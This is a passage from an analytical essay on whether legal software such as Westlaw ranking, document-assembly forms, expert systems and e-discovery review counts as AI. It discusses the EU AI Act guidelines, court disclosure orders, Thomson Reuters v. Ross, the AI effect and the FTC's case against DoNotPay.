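| Ranked search | Yes | Borderline | Yes | Probably not |
| Branching form | Depends on what it decides | Borderline | Barely | Probably not |
| Chained-rule expert system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Technology-assisted review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model research assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The language-model assistant is the easiest tool to classify as AI. It learned from data, it selects its next search, and a trainee who did the same work would seem intelligent.

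Boolean search is nearly as easy to classify. Listing every page that contains both "dog" and "owner" would take a person patience rather than intelligence. Finding the relevant decisions does take intelligence, but the lawyer supplies it by thinking to search for other words such as "hound" and "terrier". Each query has only one correct result, and the program neither reasons about the law nor learns.

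Some histories of AI nevertheless include these systems. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) mentions LITE, LEXIS and the German database JURIS as part of a second wave of AI, a shift to statistical machine learning that she dates from the 1980s to the early 2000s. LITE and LEXIS fit this account badly, because both opened before the 1980s and neither learned from data. She does not argue that they were AI. A better reason to mention them is that today's legal AI searches the collections they began.

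### Ranked search

A law librarian would seem intelligent if they answered a plain-English question with twenty cases, most of them relevant. West's ranked search did this in Turtle's tests, so it passes the Dartmouth test. UNC Law Library evidently takes a similar view, since it says that AI has helped order results on Lexis and Westlaw for decades.

Ranked search also does well as a rational agent. Suppose the screen has room for two cases out of three, and their chances of being relevant are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The expected number of relevant cases on the screen is the sum of the chances of the two that appear:

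- 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5
- 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1
- 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8

The first pair is the best choice, and the same reasoning applies to lists of any length. If a list leaves out a case that is more likely to be relevant than one it includes, swapping the two raises the sum of the chances, so the best list consists of the cases with the highest chances. The British information scientist Stephen Robertson set out this argument in 1977 as the probability ranking principle. West's scores were not true probabilities, but they only had to put the cases in the right order. The argument also assumes that the usefulness of each case doesn't depend on what else is on the list, which is false when ten decisions address the same point.

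Ranked search is harder to classify if AI is defined by technique. Turtle based it on a Bayesian inference network, a type of model that AI researchers such as Judea Pearl had developed in the 1980s for reasoning under uncertainty. But West's version reduces to an average of weighted word counts, which a spreadsheet could calculate. The formula in Turtle's patent also did not learn its weights from examples of good answers.

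Newer versions of Westlaw are easier to classify as AI. According to Montgomery-Reeves, Thomson Reuters used its headnotes to train a search function called WestSearch Plus, so at least part of Westlaw's search uses machine learning. A lawyer who has typed plain-English questions into Westlaw since 1992 may have gone from using a borderline case of AI to using a clear one without noticing.

### Forms, expert systems and document review

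A branching form and an expert system can behave identically. A HotDocs template, for example, could pick the same court as the Serbian prototype. If AI is defined by the task a program performs, either both programs are AI or neither is, but a definition based on technique may cover only the prototype.

Whether a form counts as AI under the Dartmouth definition depends on what the form decides. Nobody would call it intelligent to leave out a clause about children for a childless customer. But LegalZoom's software chose between two ways of registering a trademark, a choice people pay lawyers to make. The definition counts only behaviour, so that choice counts even if a clerk could make it by following a flow chart and nobody would call the clerk clever.

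Expert systems clearly qualify as AI if it is defined by technique. Timmer and Rietveld describe an expert system as a knowledge base compiled from what legal experts know and an inference engine that applies logical rules to it. In the nationality program, the sections of the Act were the knowledge base and Prolog was the inference engine. A branching template normally has no separate engine, but Timmer and Rietveld also count systems that turn a completed questionnaire into customised legal documents, and LegalZoom roughly fits that description.

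The template contains legal knowledge as if-then rules. These cannot be enough to make a program AI, because almost every programming language has if-then instructions. The case for calling a template program AI is slightly stronger if the program itself works out which question to ask next.

Russell and Norvig would call the branching form a simple reflex agent, one that responds to its latest input according to a fixed rule. They write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives. The form relies on its designer for everything except the user's answers. The nationality program also relied on its designers, but it had a goal, such as proving that Peter was a citizen, and tried different rules until it reached that goal.

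Technology-assisted review meets all four definitions. It learns from marked examples, and some versions select the documents they would learn most from. Sorting documents can take intelligence, even if David Lola used no legal judgement in doing it. For example, a reviewer needs intelligence to realise that minutes beginning "We all know why we're here" are about an accident.

### How the EU Act treats older software

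The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* deal at length with the word "infers". The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and issued the final text on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission declined to list every program that is or is not AI, because each one needs its own assessment.

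Recital 12, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, excludes "simpler traditional software" and programs that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" from the definition of AI. It includes machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge that "infer from encoded knowledge".

The Commission excludes Boolean search as basic data processing, a category that also includes ordinary spreadsheets and any other program that follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. One of its examples is a database that can "find all customers who purchased a specific product in the last month". A search for all court decisions that contain a specific word is the same kind of query.

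Ranked search is harder to classify, but it seems to fit better under the exclusion for basic data processing. It uses a fixed formula based mainly on word counts. The Commission treats software that calculates an average from a survey as basic data processing, and counting words is not much more complex. The Commission also suggests that long and settled use may show that a system does no more than basic processing, and word weighting was decades old when the Act passed. But it says that systems with knowledge encoded by experts can reason by "sorting, searching, matching, chaining", and a seller who wanted the AI label could cite West's list of legal phrases and its key numbers as examples of such knowledge.

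However, age is an odd reason not to count a program as AI, since a new program that used the same formula would work the same way. The criterion also builds something like the AI effect into the guidelines. The AI effect is the claimed tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it is familiar.

Recital 12 gives conflicting guidance on expert systems. One part suggests excluding the nationality program, because people alone wrote its rules, while the other suggests including it, because it drew conclusions from encoded knowledge. The Commission mostly favours including expert systems. It lists them among the AI techniques and gives early medical ones, which held the knowledge of doctors, as a prominent example. It also cites an international standard that defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". The nationality program reasoned in this way from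 Peter's birth and his father's status.

A sensible way to reconcile the two halves is to ask whether people wrote only the rules or also the route from the questions to the answer. In a branching form they wrote both, so the form is probably outside the Act. The nationality program is probably covered, but this is not certain, because elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining why those are not AI.

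Technology-assisted review has a stronger claim to be AI. The Commission's example of learning from labelled data is a spam filter, which people train by marking emails as spam or not spam. People train review software the same way, by marking documents as relevant or not relevant. The two are similar because Gordon Cormack, who helped test review software on the Enron emails, had earlier worked on spam filters.

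The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". A broad reading of this exclusion could cover document review tools, since logistic regression is a standard way to find their word weights. But people also build spam filters with logistic regression, so that reading would contradict the Commission's own example.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, apparently without changing its definition of AI. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes delays to some requirements, simpler obligations for smaller organisations and wider restrictions on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendments as keeping the law's main provisions. The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendments mainly gave the EU more time.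 According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), since updated, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

Whether a private lawyer's search tool counts as AI under the Act makes little difference, because the European Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under it. The classification matters more for tools that courts use, because the Act generally treats AI that helps judges to research and interpret the law as high-risk. The seller of such a system must meet a long list of duties, and Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover. A company that sells courts a search tool would therefore want to know whether its ranking counts as inference.

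### Court orders on disclosing AI

American and Canadian lawyers faced this problem earlier. In May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that a lawyer had used ChatGPT for research and that his side had cited six apparently non-existent cases. Judges began issuing orders within days. Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown collected and criticised these orders in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023). Grossman had worked with Cormack on the Enron comparison, and Grimm is a former federal judge.

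| Who issued the order (2023) | What lawyers had to disclose or certify |
|---|---|
| Judge Starr, Texas, 30 May | That they had not used generative AI for drafting, or that a person would check what it wrote |
| Judge Baylson, Pennsylvania, 6 June | Any use of "Artificial Intelligence" in preparing a filing |
| Judge Fuentes, Illinois, 8 June | Use of generative AI for research or drafting, with the name of the tool |
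| Court of King's Bench, Manitoba, 23 June | How they had used artificial intelligence in preparing a filing |

Baylson and the Manitoba court did not limit their orders to generative AI. Grossman and her co-authors asked whether a lawyer would now have to report using Grammarly, which corrects writing, or the plain-English search in a legal database, "even though there is no risk of fake citations".

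Whether a lawyer has to disclose a Westlaw search in Baylson's court depends on the definition of AI. Suppose she typed in a question, read the cases and cited three of them. If AI means any system for tasks that typically require human intelligence, she has to disclose the search. If it means machine learning, she has to disclose it only if the ranking was trained on examples, which she may have no way of knowing. If she instead typed a Boolean query and sorted the results by date, she probably has nothing to disclose under either definition. UNC Law Library raises the same problem about an order from Judge Alice Benton in Fulton County, Georgia, and warns that lawyers may be using AI without knowing it.

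Baylson was responding to invented cases, so he probably did not have Westlaw's ranking in mind. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* summarises an interview with him, calls his order "fairly broad" and quotes him as saying that he is "not banning AI". In his Texas order, Starr told lawyers to check a chatbot's work against printed reporters or "traditional legal databases". Under Baylson's order in Pennsylvania, lawyers might have to disclose their use of those same databases.

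Some courts have tried to avoid the difficulty by exempting traditional research software, such as Lexis and Westlaw, by name. That worked better when those names referred only to search tools. Both companies now sell tools that write answers, so lawyers could read the exemption as covering the kind of program that caused the problem.

A judge who wants to prevent fake citations can require lawyers to read every case they cite, without having to define AI. Grossman and her co-authors point out that under federal Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing already promises that she has made reasonable inquiries. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and two neighbouring states, considered a special rule on AI and decided against it. Grimm called this a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

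### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence sold a legal search engine. A lawyer asked a question in ordinary language, and the program returned passages from a collection of about ten million court opinions without writing any text of its own. It began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto, whose idea for an IBM competition was a program that could answer legal questions without Boolean or keyword searches.

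To train its program, Ross hired LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memoranda. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The program learned from these to recognise a good answer, much as review software learns from marked documents. Timmer and Rietveld also group Ross with discovery software, calling both data-centric systems.

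The writers based many of the questions on West's headnotes. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued Ross for breach of copyright in 2020, and Ross shut down early the next year. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused to decide the case without a trial, but in February 2025 he ruled that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first American court decision on fair use and AI training data.

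The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Ross asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judges refused on 2 December and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Supreme Court accepts only a small fraction of such requests.

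In a footnote to her opinion for the Third Circuit, Montgomery-Reeves explains that AI "here refers to machine learning technology" that improves by analysing examples of inputs and outputs. Ross's program fits this definition, but Boolean search and the nationality program do not, because neither learned from examples.

The definition had little effect on who won. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She ruled against Ross because the headnotes were original enough for copyright and Ross had used them to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. A rival that had copied the headnotes into a printed digest would presumably have lost too.

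The label does affect how far the ruling reaches. The judges stressed that Ross's program was not generative and would not create any new expression. Companies that train chatbots on copyrighted text can therefore argue that their case is different, while publishers can argue that copying for training is the same act whatever the program later produces. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says copyright lawyers expect other courts to face this argument almost immediately.

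### Too broad or too narrow

An obvious objection to a broad definition is that it makes every program AI. Before electronic computers, the US Army employed people to calculate the paths of shells, and anyone good at it would have seemed intelligent. The Dartmouth definition would therefore count ENIAC, the 1945 computer built to do these calculations, as AI, along with any pocket calculator. If a court used this definition in a rule requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI, they would have to disclose using a computer to count the words in a brief.

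Russell and Norvig acknowledge the same problem. They write that one could describe a calculator as an agent that responds to "2 + 2 =" by displaying 4, but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They place AI at the more interesting end of a range, where machines have a lot of computing power and make nontrivial decisions. This is a reasonable way to choose what goes in a textbook, but it is much less useful to a judge or regulator, who has to say where on the range the rules start to apply.

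The EU also began with a broad definition. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation among AI techniques. Read literally, the list would have covered West's ranked search and perhaps any program that calculated an average. Legislators removed the list and relied on the word "infers" instead.

Narrow definitions, by contrast, exclude too much. Bex writes that symbolic methods dominated research on AI and law for most of its history, and that machine learning took over only after 2015. The field's main conference, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, began in 1987. If AI means only machine learning, as in Montgomery-Reeves's footnote, then for almost thirty years most of the conference's papers were not about AI.

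Even more strangely, the European Commission's guidelines exclude classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding a good enough solution) from the definition. Their example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by a formula. Claude Shannon described how to write such a program in 1950, five years before he helped propose the Dartmouth workshop.

Expert systems fit well under a definition of AI based on what researchers have long claimed as AI, because people built them to reproduce an expert's reasoning and published them as AI. Ranked search fits less well. The 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook has a section on information retrieval, but the subject also has its own journals and conferences, and many of its researchers never called their work AI. Branching forms hardly fit at all. Sprowl's drafting language did interest AI researchers,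 but a typical will-writing website adopted only its if-then condition, which programmers had used since the 1950s without thinking of it as intelligence.

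## Whether these tools lost the name AI once they worked

Perhaps LEXIS and will-writing websites only seem unlike AI because they have worked for so long. Writers on AI now call this pattern the AI effect, and the historian Pamela McCorduck noticed it in other fields. In a passage that Krašovec quotes in *The AI effect today* (2025), she wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking".

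Many people know the idea from a saying of the computer scientist Larry Tesler, usually quoted as "Artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler says that this is a misquotation and that he actually said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who believe that intelligence makes humans unique and therefore decide that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

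For legal software, the AI effect suggests an argument:

1. Search systems and form programs did work that people thought needed intelligence.
2. People called these tools AI while they were new.
3. People dropped the name once the tools became routine.
4. The tools should therefore count as AI.

### What people called the search systems

Participants at the American Bar Association's 1972 conference in Atlanta, where Rubin announced LEXIS, also heard about IBM's STAIRS, the Justice Department's JURIS and the Canadian QUIC/LAW. They favoured full text, and they agreed that a lawyer still had to decide whether a case was really relevant and how to use it in an argument. They regarded this as the actual legal research. Voedisch, who used the published proceedings, sums up their view by calling the programs "search" systems that assist the lawyer's "research". The usual name became "computer-assisted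 legal research", which he thinks supports the same distinction.

Other names from the period were just as modest. STAIRS stood for Storage and Information Retrieval System, and JURIS for Justice Retrieval and Inquiry System. The bar association's committee of the early 1960s dealt with "electronic data retrieval".

AI researchers did not count the databases as AI either. In 1970, Bruce Buchanan, who worked on AI at Stanford, and Thomas Headrick, who had trained as a lawyer, published *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*. They urged lawyers and computer scientists to work together on programs that would model how lawyers think. They also reviewed the search systems of the day and objected that all of them assumed a computer could only fetch documents for the lawyer to digest.

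Buchanan and Headrick wanted a program that understood some of what it read. It would not assume that a case before a Judge Banks was about banking, or that a case about a parent corporation's misdeeds was about child abuse. They thought the creative side of legal research would be harder still, because it meant raising the computer from "a quick librarian to a sophisticated information processor".

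Buchanan and Headrick did not credit statistical search with much more. In some experimental systems, including one at George Washington University, the computer calculated which words tended to occur in the same documents. A search for "automobile" could also bring up documents about trucks or highways. They called this an aid to the lawyer's imagination, but said it did not help with the more important task of using the results.

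These dates count against the idea that LEXIS lost the name AI by succeeding. Krašovec points out that people who show the AI effect deny a program's intelligence only after it has done the task, but Buchanan and Headrick wrote three years before LEXIS went on general sale, and the Atlanta conference took place one year before. Aspen, the company that grew out of Horty's work, was already selling searches in 1970, but there is no sign that Horty's method was ever called AI. He described it in 1962 as "key words in combination".

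Neither the conference speakers nor Buchanan and Headrick were neutral. The speakers were promoting their systems to lawyers, who probably preferred a machine that assisted them to one that reasoned for them. Buchanan and Headrick were recommending a new kind of research, so they had reason to stress what existing systems lacked. But a working commercial product would have been good publicity for AI, and Buchanan and Headrick still did not claim the existing systems as AI.

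People also probably did not think the computer was taking over intelligent work. OBAR's founders, for instance, had at first wanted the computer to save them from fetching books. The best counterexample is indexing, because LEXIS did without the trained editors who chose headings for decisions. But its program did not choose headings either. Lawyers now had to supply the intelligence themselves, by guessing which words the judge had used.

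Since then, people have increasingly called legal search AI. In *AI and Law*, a history of the research field, Rissland, Ashley and Loui describe Carole Hafner's 1978 doctoral thesis as an AI approach to legal retrieval. Her system covered negotiable instruments, such as cheques, and stored legal ideas as a network of linked concepts to go beyond matching keywords. Calling this an AI approach would make little sense if keyword search were already AI. Interest grew again in the 1990s with better search engines, the web and programs that learned to extract information from text. Westlaw now trains part of its search on examples. UNC Law Library applies the name AI to rankings that are decades old, which is the opposite of the AI effect, where old tools lose the name.

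### Sprowl's two titles

There is a stronger case that document assembly was once called AI. James Sprowl titled his 1979 article about his drafting program *Automating the Legal Reasoning Process*, and most lawyers would say that legal reasoning takes intelligence. The title does not mention AI, but Tesler's saying was also about intelligence.

A year later Sprowl published a chapter with a plainer title, "Automated Assembly of Legal Documents", in the collection *Computer Science and Law*. Daskalopulu and Sergot list it in their bibliography. He may have chosen the plainer title because he was writing for different readers. His program was hardly routine by 1980, since the foundation had still been testing a prototype in 1979.

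The programs also changed. Most commercial products left out the statutory rules that Sprowl's program could apply. If people no longer associate drafting software with legal reasoning, one good explanation is that most of it does less reasoning than Sprowl intended.

AI researchers did take an interest in drafting. Daskalopulu and Sergot also cite a 1992 paper on document assembly by Thomas Gordon, in the book *Expert Systems in Law*. The same year, the new journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published a report by Marc Lauritsen on commercial tools for building legal practice systems. However, a journal may cover a tool because AI could improve it, so such coverage is weak evidence that anyone regarded the tool as AI.

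The closest parallel to McCorduck's chorus comes from Lauritsen, who recalled in 2023 that document assembly and expert systems were "all the rage" in the 1980s. He writes that academics now often regard them as "embarrassingly primitive", although they have brought significant benefits. He adds that he and his colleagues were "mostly wrong" to expect a revolution in legal services. Some of the loss of respect therefore came from disappointment rather than from taking a success for granted.

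### Why expert systems fit better

People called expert systems AI from the start. When the rules were clear, the programs could answer questions that clients might otherwise have paid a lawyer to answer, and some of the programs became routine. Rissland and colleagues write that by the mid-1990s the techniques were mature enough for government agencies to rely on, especially in the Netherlands and Australia.

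SCL's *W(h)ither AI and Law?* (2004) gives examples of working legal programs that people had begun to call something other than AI, as the AI effect predicts. Its author, Alastair Morrison, had written a thesis on legal AI and then left the field because he doubted that it would be of practical use. By 2004 the company SoftLaw had built systems with tens of thousands of rules for the Australian government, and the law firms Linklaters and Clifford Chance were offering rule-based advice online. Morrison thought lawyers would recognise such systems more easily under fashionable names such as "workflows" and "commoditised work product".

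Many other expert systems lost the name because they had failed. Leith says researchers switched to the term "decision support system" after the programs had gone mostly unused. *FÆRDXEL* (2024), a paper about an expert system for Danish traffic law, reports that research on legal expert systems slowed in the 2000s and that very little has appeared since 2010. The AI effect concerns techniques that succeed, so it does not explain this part of the history.

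The name AI did not disappear completely. Morrison called the if-then rule the one AI tool that had proved successful in legal practice, and he included the rules behind web-based document assembly. The European Commission still lists expert systems among AI techniques.

Krašovec thinks people wrongly deny that AI is intelligent, yet he calls rule-based AI, the leading AI of the 1980s, unintelligent because it only applied preset rules. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that suit the surroundings, and argues that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's chatbots, has this ability. His definition would have excluded the British nationality program in 1983 as firmly as it does now, so his view is not an example of the AI effect, which involves changing the standard after a program has met it.

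Even where people did drop the name, the tools need not count as AI. People may stop calling a program intelligent because they are used to it, or because they have learned that the task takes less intelligence than they thought. In 1955, a clerk who could name every Pennsylvania statute containing the words "retarded child" would have seemed brilliant. Horty's computer could do this from a list of words without understanding any of them, so the task seems to take memory more than intelligence. The original label may also have been a mistake or a sales pitch, in which case people were right to drop it.

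### Reports of slow progress

The AI effect could also have led surveys to understate how much AI lawyers used, if they stopped counting tools as AI once the tools worked. *AI and law* (1995), a review in the field's journal, said that research results were reaching legal practice at a "disturbingly slow" pace. Engle (2002), in *Smoke and Mirrors or Science?*, wrote that most computer science in law had gone into teaching programs and databases, and that there had been only "limited work" on using AI to model legal decisions. In the same year, Anja Oskamp and Marc Lauritsen published an article titled *AI in Law Practice? So far, not much*.

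Whether "not much" was right depends partly on what counts as AI. If a HotDocs template counts, the estimate was too low, because law firms were already using HotDocs. If only programs that model legal argument count, it was probably about right. Morrison also cites Oskamp and Lauritsen's own caution that law firms keep their AI tools secret from competitors, so a survey would miss some of them.

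The field's choice of topics also made progress look slow. Morrison attended the 2003 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, where most papers dealt with logical models of argument, formal descriptions of legal concepts, or the logic of duties and permissions. Only part of the last day covered work that he thought a practising lawyer might find relevant. That work included a paper from Thomson-West, then Westlaw's owner, on sorting lawyers' questions into types so that searches would return fewer irrelevant cases.

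Morrison blamed this on researchers who saw law mainly as an interesting place to test their theories. But researchers in any field tend to prefer unsolved problems and leave working methods to companies. A field that does this will always seem to have produced little, even if nobody denies that its earlier programs were intelligent. This milder version of the AI effect fits the legal evidence better than the idea that lawyers stopped noticing a technology once it became familiar.

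The closest legal parallel to "but that's not thinking" concerns HYPO, a research program that Rissland and Ashley first reported on in 1984. HYPO compared a new trade secrets dispute with earlier decisions and produced arguments for both sides. In 2001 the law professor Cass Sunstein nevertheless maintained that AI could not reason by analogy. According to a summary in the A2J Clinic Library, he thought programs could recognise simple similarities between cases but not the principle that connects them. Buchanan and Headrick had already stressed the importance of analogy in 1970, so Sunstein had not invented a new test to exclude HYPO. He also accepted that programs might soon overcome the limitation.

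### Form programs sold as robot lawyers

The opposite of the AI effect happened in the 2010s, when some sellers gave the name AI to a kind of program that had long existed without it. Robot Lawyer LISA, a British website, offered a single document, a non-disclosure agreement, in which people promise to keep information secret. It used Neota Logic, a platform for building expert systems. The user answered questions and received a contract, much as on LegalZoom, except that the other party could go through the questions too.

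When an American user without a company number typed "don't have one", LISA put those words into his contract. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, found two problems in the wording and guidance within two minutes, but he still thought a customer might do better with LISA than with an agreement picked at random from the internet. LISA's terms stated that it did not give legal advice and that users should get their own.

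If LISA is AI, so are most other interactive form programs, and the label gives customers no reason to choose LISA over them. But the label does attract attention, because journalists are more likely to write about a robot lawyer than about another website with a contract form.

Krašovec contrasts the AI effect with the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA gave simple preprogrammed responses, yet users credited it with feelings and understanding. A company that calls a questionnaire a robot lawyer encourages customers to make the same mistake.

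DoNotPay, which began with parking fines, promised much more than LISA. It charged $36 every two months and advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", which could write "ironclad" legal letters and sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website displayed a quotation comparing the robot with human lawyers and attributed it to the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's website open to young people.

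The *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, describes what customers received. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault could give only a short phrase about what had happened. The chatbot then invited further questions, but answered all of them with the same irrelevant message about personal details. The customer received a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. The eviction interview described earlier would have been more useful, because it at least includes questions about possible defences.

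The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay had not tested the quality of most of its legal documents and had not hired lawyers to do so. The State Bar of California was investigating the company for unauthorised practice of law, and in January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive promised the Bar to stop using the description "robot lawyer". The FTC found the phrase in the company's advertising in 2023.

DoNotPay was more than a form program wrongly labelled AI. According to the complaint, it also used a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to ChatGPT, though none of these had been trained on a complete and current collection of American law. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) calls it a generative AI system. The FTC was more guarded in its letters to people who had commented on the case, writing that the service "purportedly" used an AI chatbot.

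The case therefore did not depend on whether DoNotPay was AI. In the same letters, the FTC (2025) described the core deception as "overstating the legal capabilities" of the service. The same advertisements for an ordinary form program would have been just as misleading. Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, wrote separately to stress that the FTC was enforcing honest advertising, not regulating AI as such. He also doubted that the public would benefit from enforcing lawyers' monopoly against a program that gave accurate legal advice or one that honestly promised less.

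DoNotPay settled with the FTC under a *Decision and Order* that the commissioners approved unanimously in January 2025. It had to pay $193,000 and notify customers who had signed up between 2021 and 2023, and it may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order's formal findings cover only the company's identity and the FTC's authority over the case. The account of the half-page letters is therefore an allegation untested at a hearing.

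### What the old tools can tell us about current AI

A vice-president of Neota Logic, the maker of LISA's platform, often had to argue about whether his product was AI. He answered that it doesn't matter whether a product fits somebody's definition, as long as it solves a real problem better than the alternatives. This is sound advice for a buyer. A tenant facing eviction needs to know whether the document states the right defence, which she can't learn from the name of the technique.

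However, the name can mislead people who use the history of legal software to predict the effects of current AI. They may reach hasty conclusions if they rely on the name instead of asking how the old and new tools are alike. Someone who counts databases and form programs as AI might reason that lawyers have had AI for about fifty years, during which their numbers grew and their work became more expensive, and so expect the latest kind to change little as well. If the old tools don't count as AI, people might instead conclude that there is no precedent and that anything could happen.

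The strongest reason for relying on the past is that the conditions of legal practice have changed less than the software. Many lawyers still charge by the hour, states still restrict who may give legal advice, and each side in a lawsuit can still use a better tool against the other. Lauritsen thinks hourly billing has survived partly because firms need a lot of help to choose, build and maintain automated systems, and to turn them into products they can sell. A better language model might make these systems easier to build, but it would not by itself determine how a firm charges its clients.

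People hoped that OBAR in the 1960s and expert systems in the 1980s would make legal services cheaper, so a forecaster should not treat similar hopes for today's tools as evidence that their effects will be large.

*Will AI transform law?*, an essay written about a year after DoNotPay claimed to have a robot lawyer that could argue before the Supreme Court, says that legal technology companies had long used automation and AI to process information, for example to find relevant documents in discovery. These tasks usually have a clear right answer, so companies could already build and test a special program for each one. The essay therefore predicts that language models will bring gradual improvement there. It argues that AI would matter far more if it could do tasks requiring judgement, such as drafting court papers, but expresses doubt that AI was good enough at the time.

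The main objection to judging current AI by the old tools is that the old tools did a smaller part of a lawyer's work. Suppose that out of every 100 hours, a lawyer spends 10 finding cases, 50 reading, analysing and drafting, and 40 dealing with clients, opponents and courts. Even a perfect search engine can save only 10 hours, while a program that halves the time for reading, analysis and drafting saves 25. A forecaster who knew only that search engines had saved a few hours could not estimate the second figure. The past is a better guide to the remaining 40 hours, which neither program shortens.

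The techniques differ too. *Thirty years of artificial intelligence and law* (2022) describes the field's move from symbolic methods to machine learning, especially learning from ordinary text. A language model can help with an eviction, a will and a gas contract without anyone writing separate rules for each. This avoids much of the upkeep that made expert systems expensive, so their record is weaker evidence about language models. Someone still has to check the models' answers, which may offset part of the saving.

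Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Lauritsen's generation expected too much change in the legal profession. In 2004, Morrison looked back on the same period and expected too little of the technology, writing that the more sophisticated AI techniques were unlikely to produce practical results "in the foreseeable future, if ever". The doubts about drafting in *Will AI transform law?* are also out of date, since lawyers now use language models to draft briefs and memoranda.

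The old tools are therefore better evidence of how slowly law firms, courts and regulators adapt than of what a program can do. In 1972 the lawyers in Atlanta agreed that the computer would do the searching but leave the research to lawyers. A program that reads the cases, decides which ones matter and writes the memorandum does much of the work they reserved for lawyers, which no earlier legal tool in wide use did.
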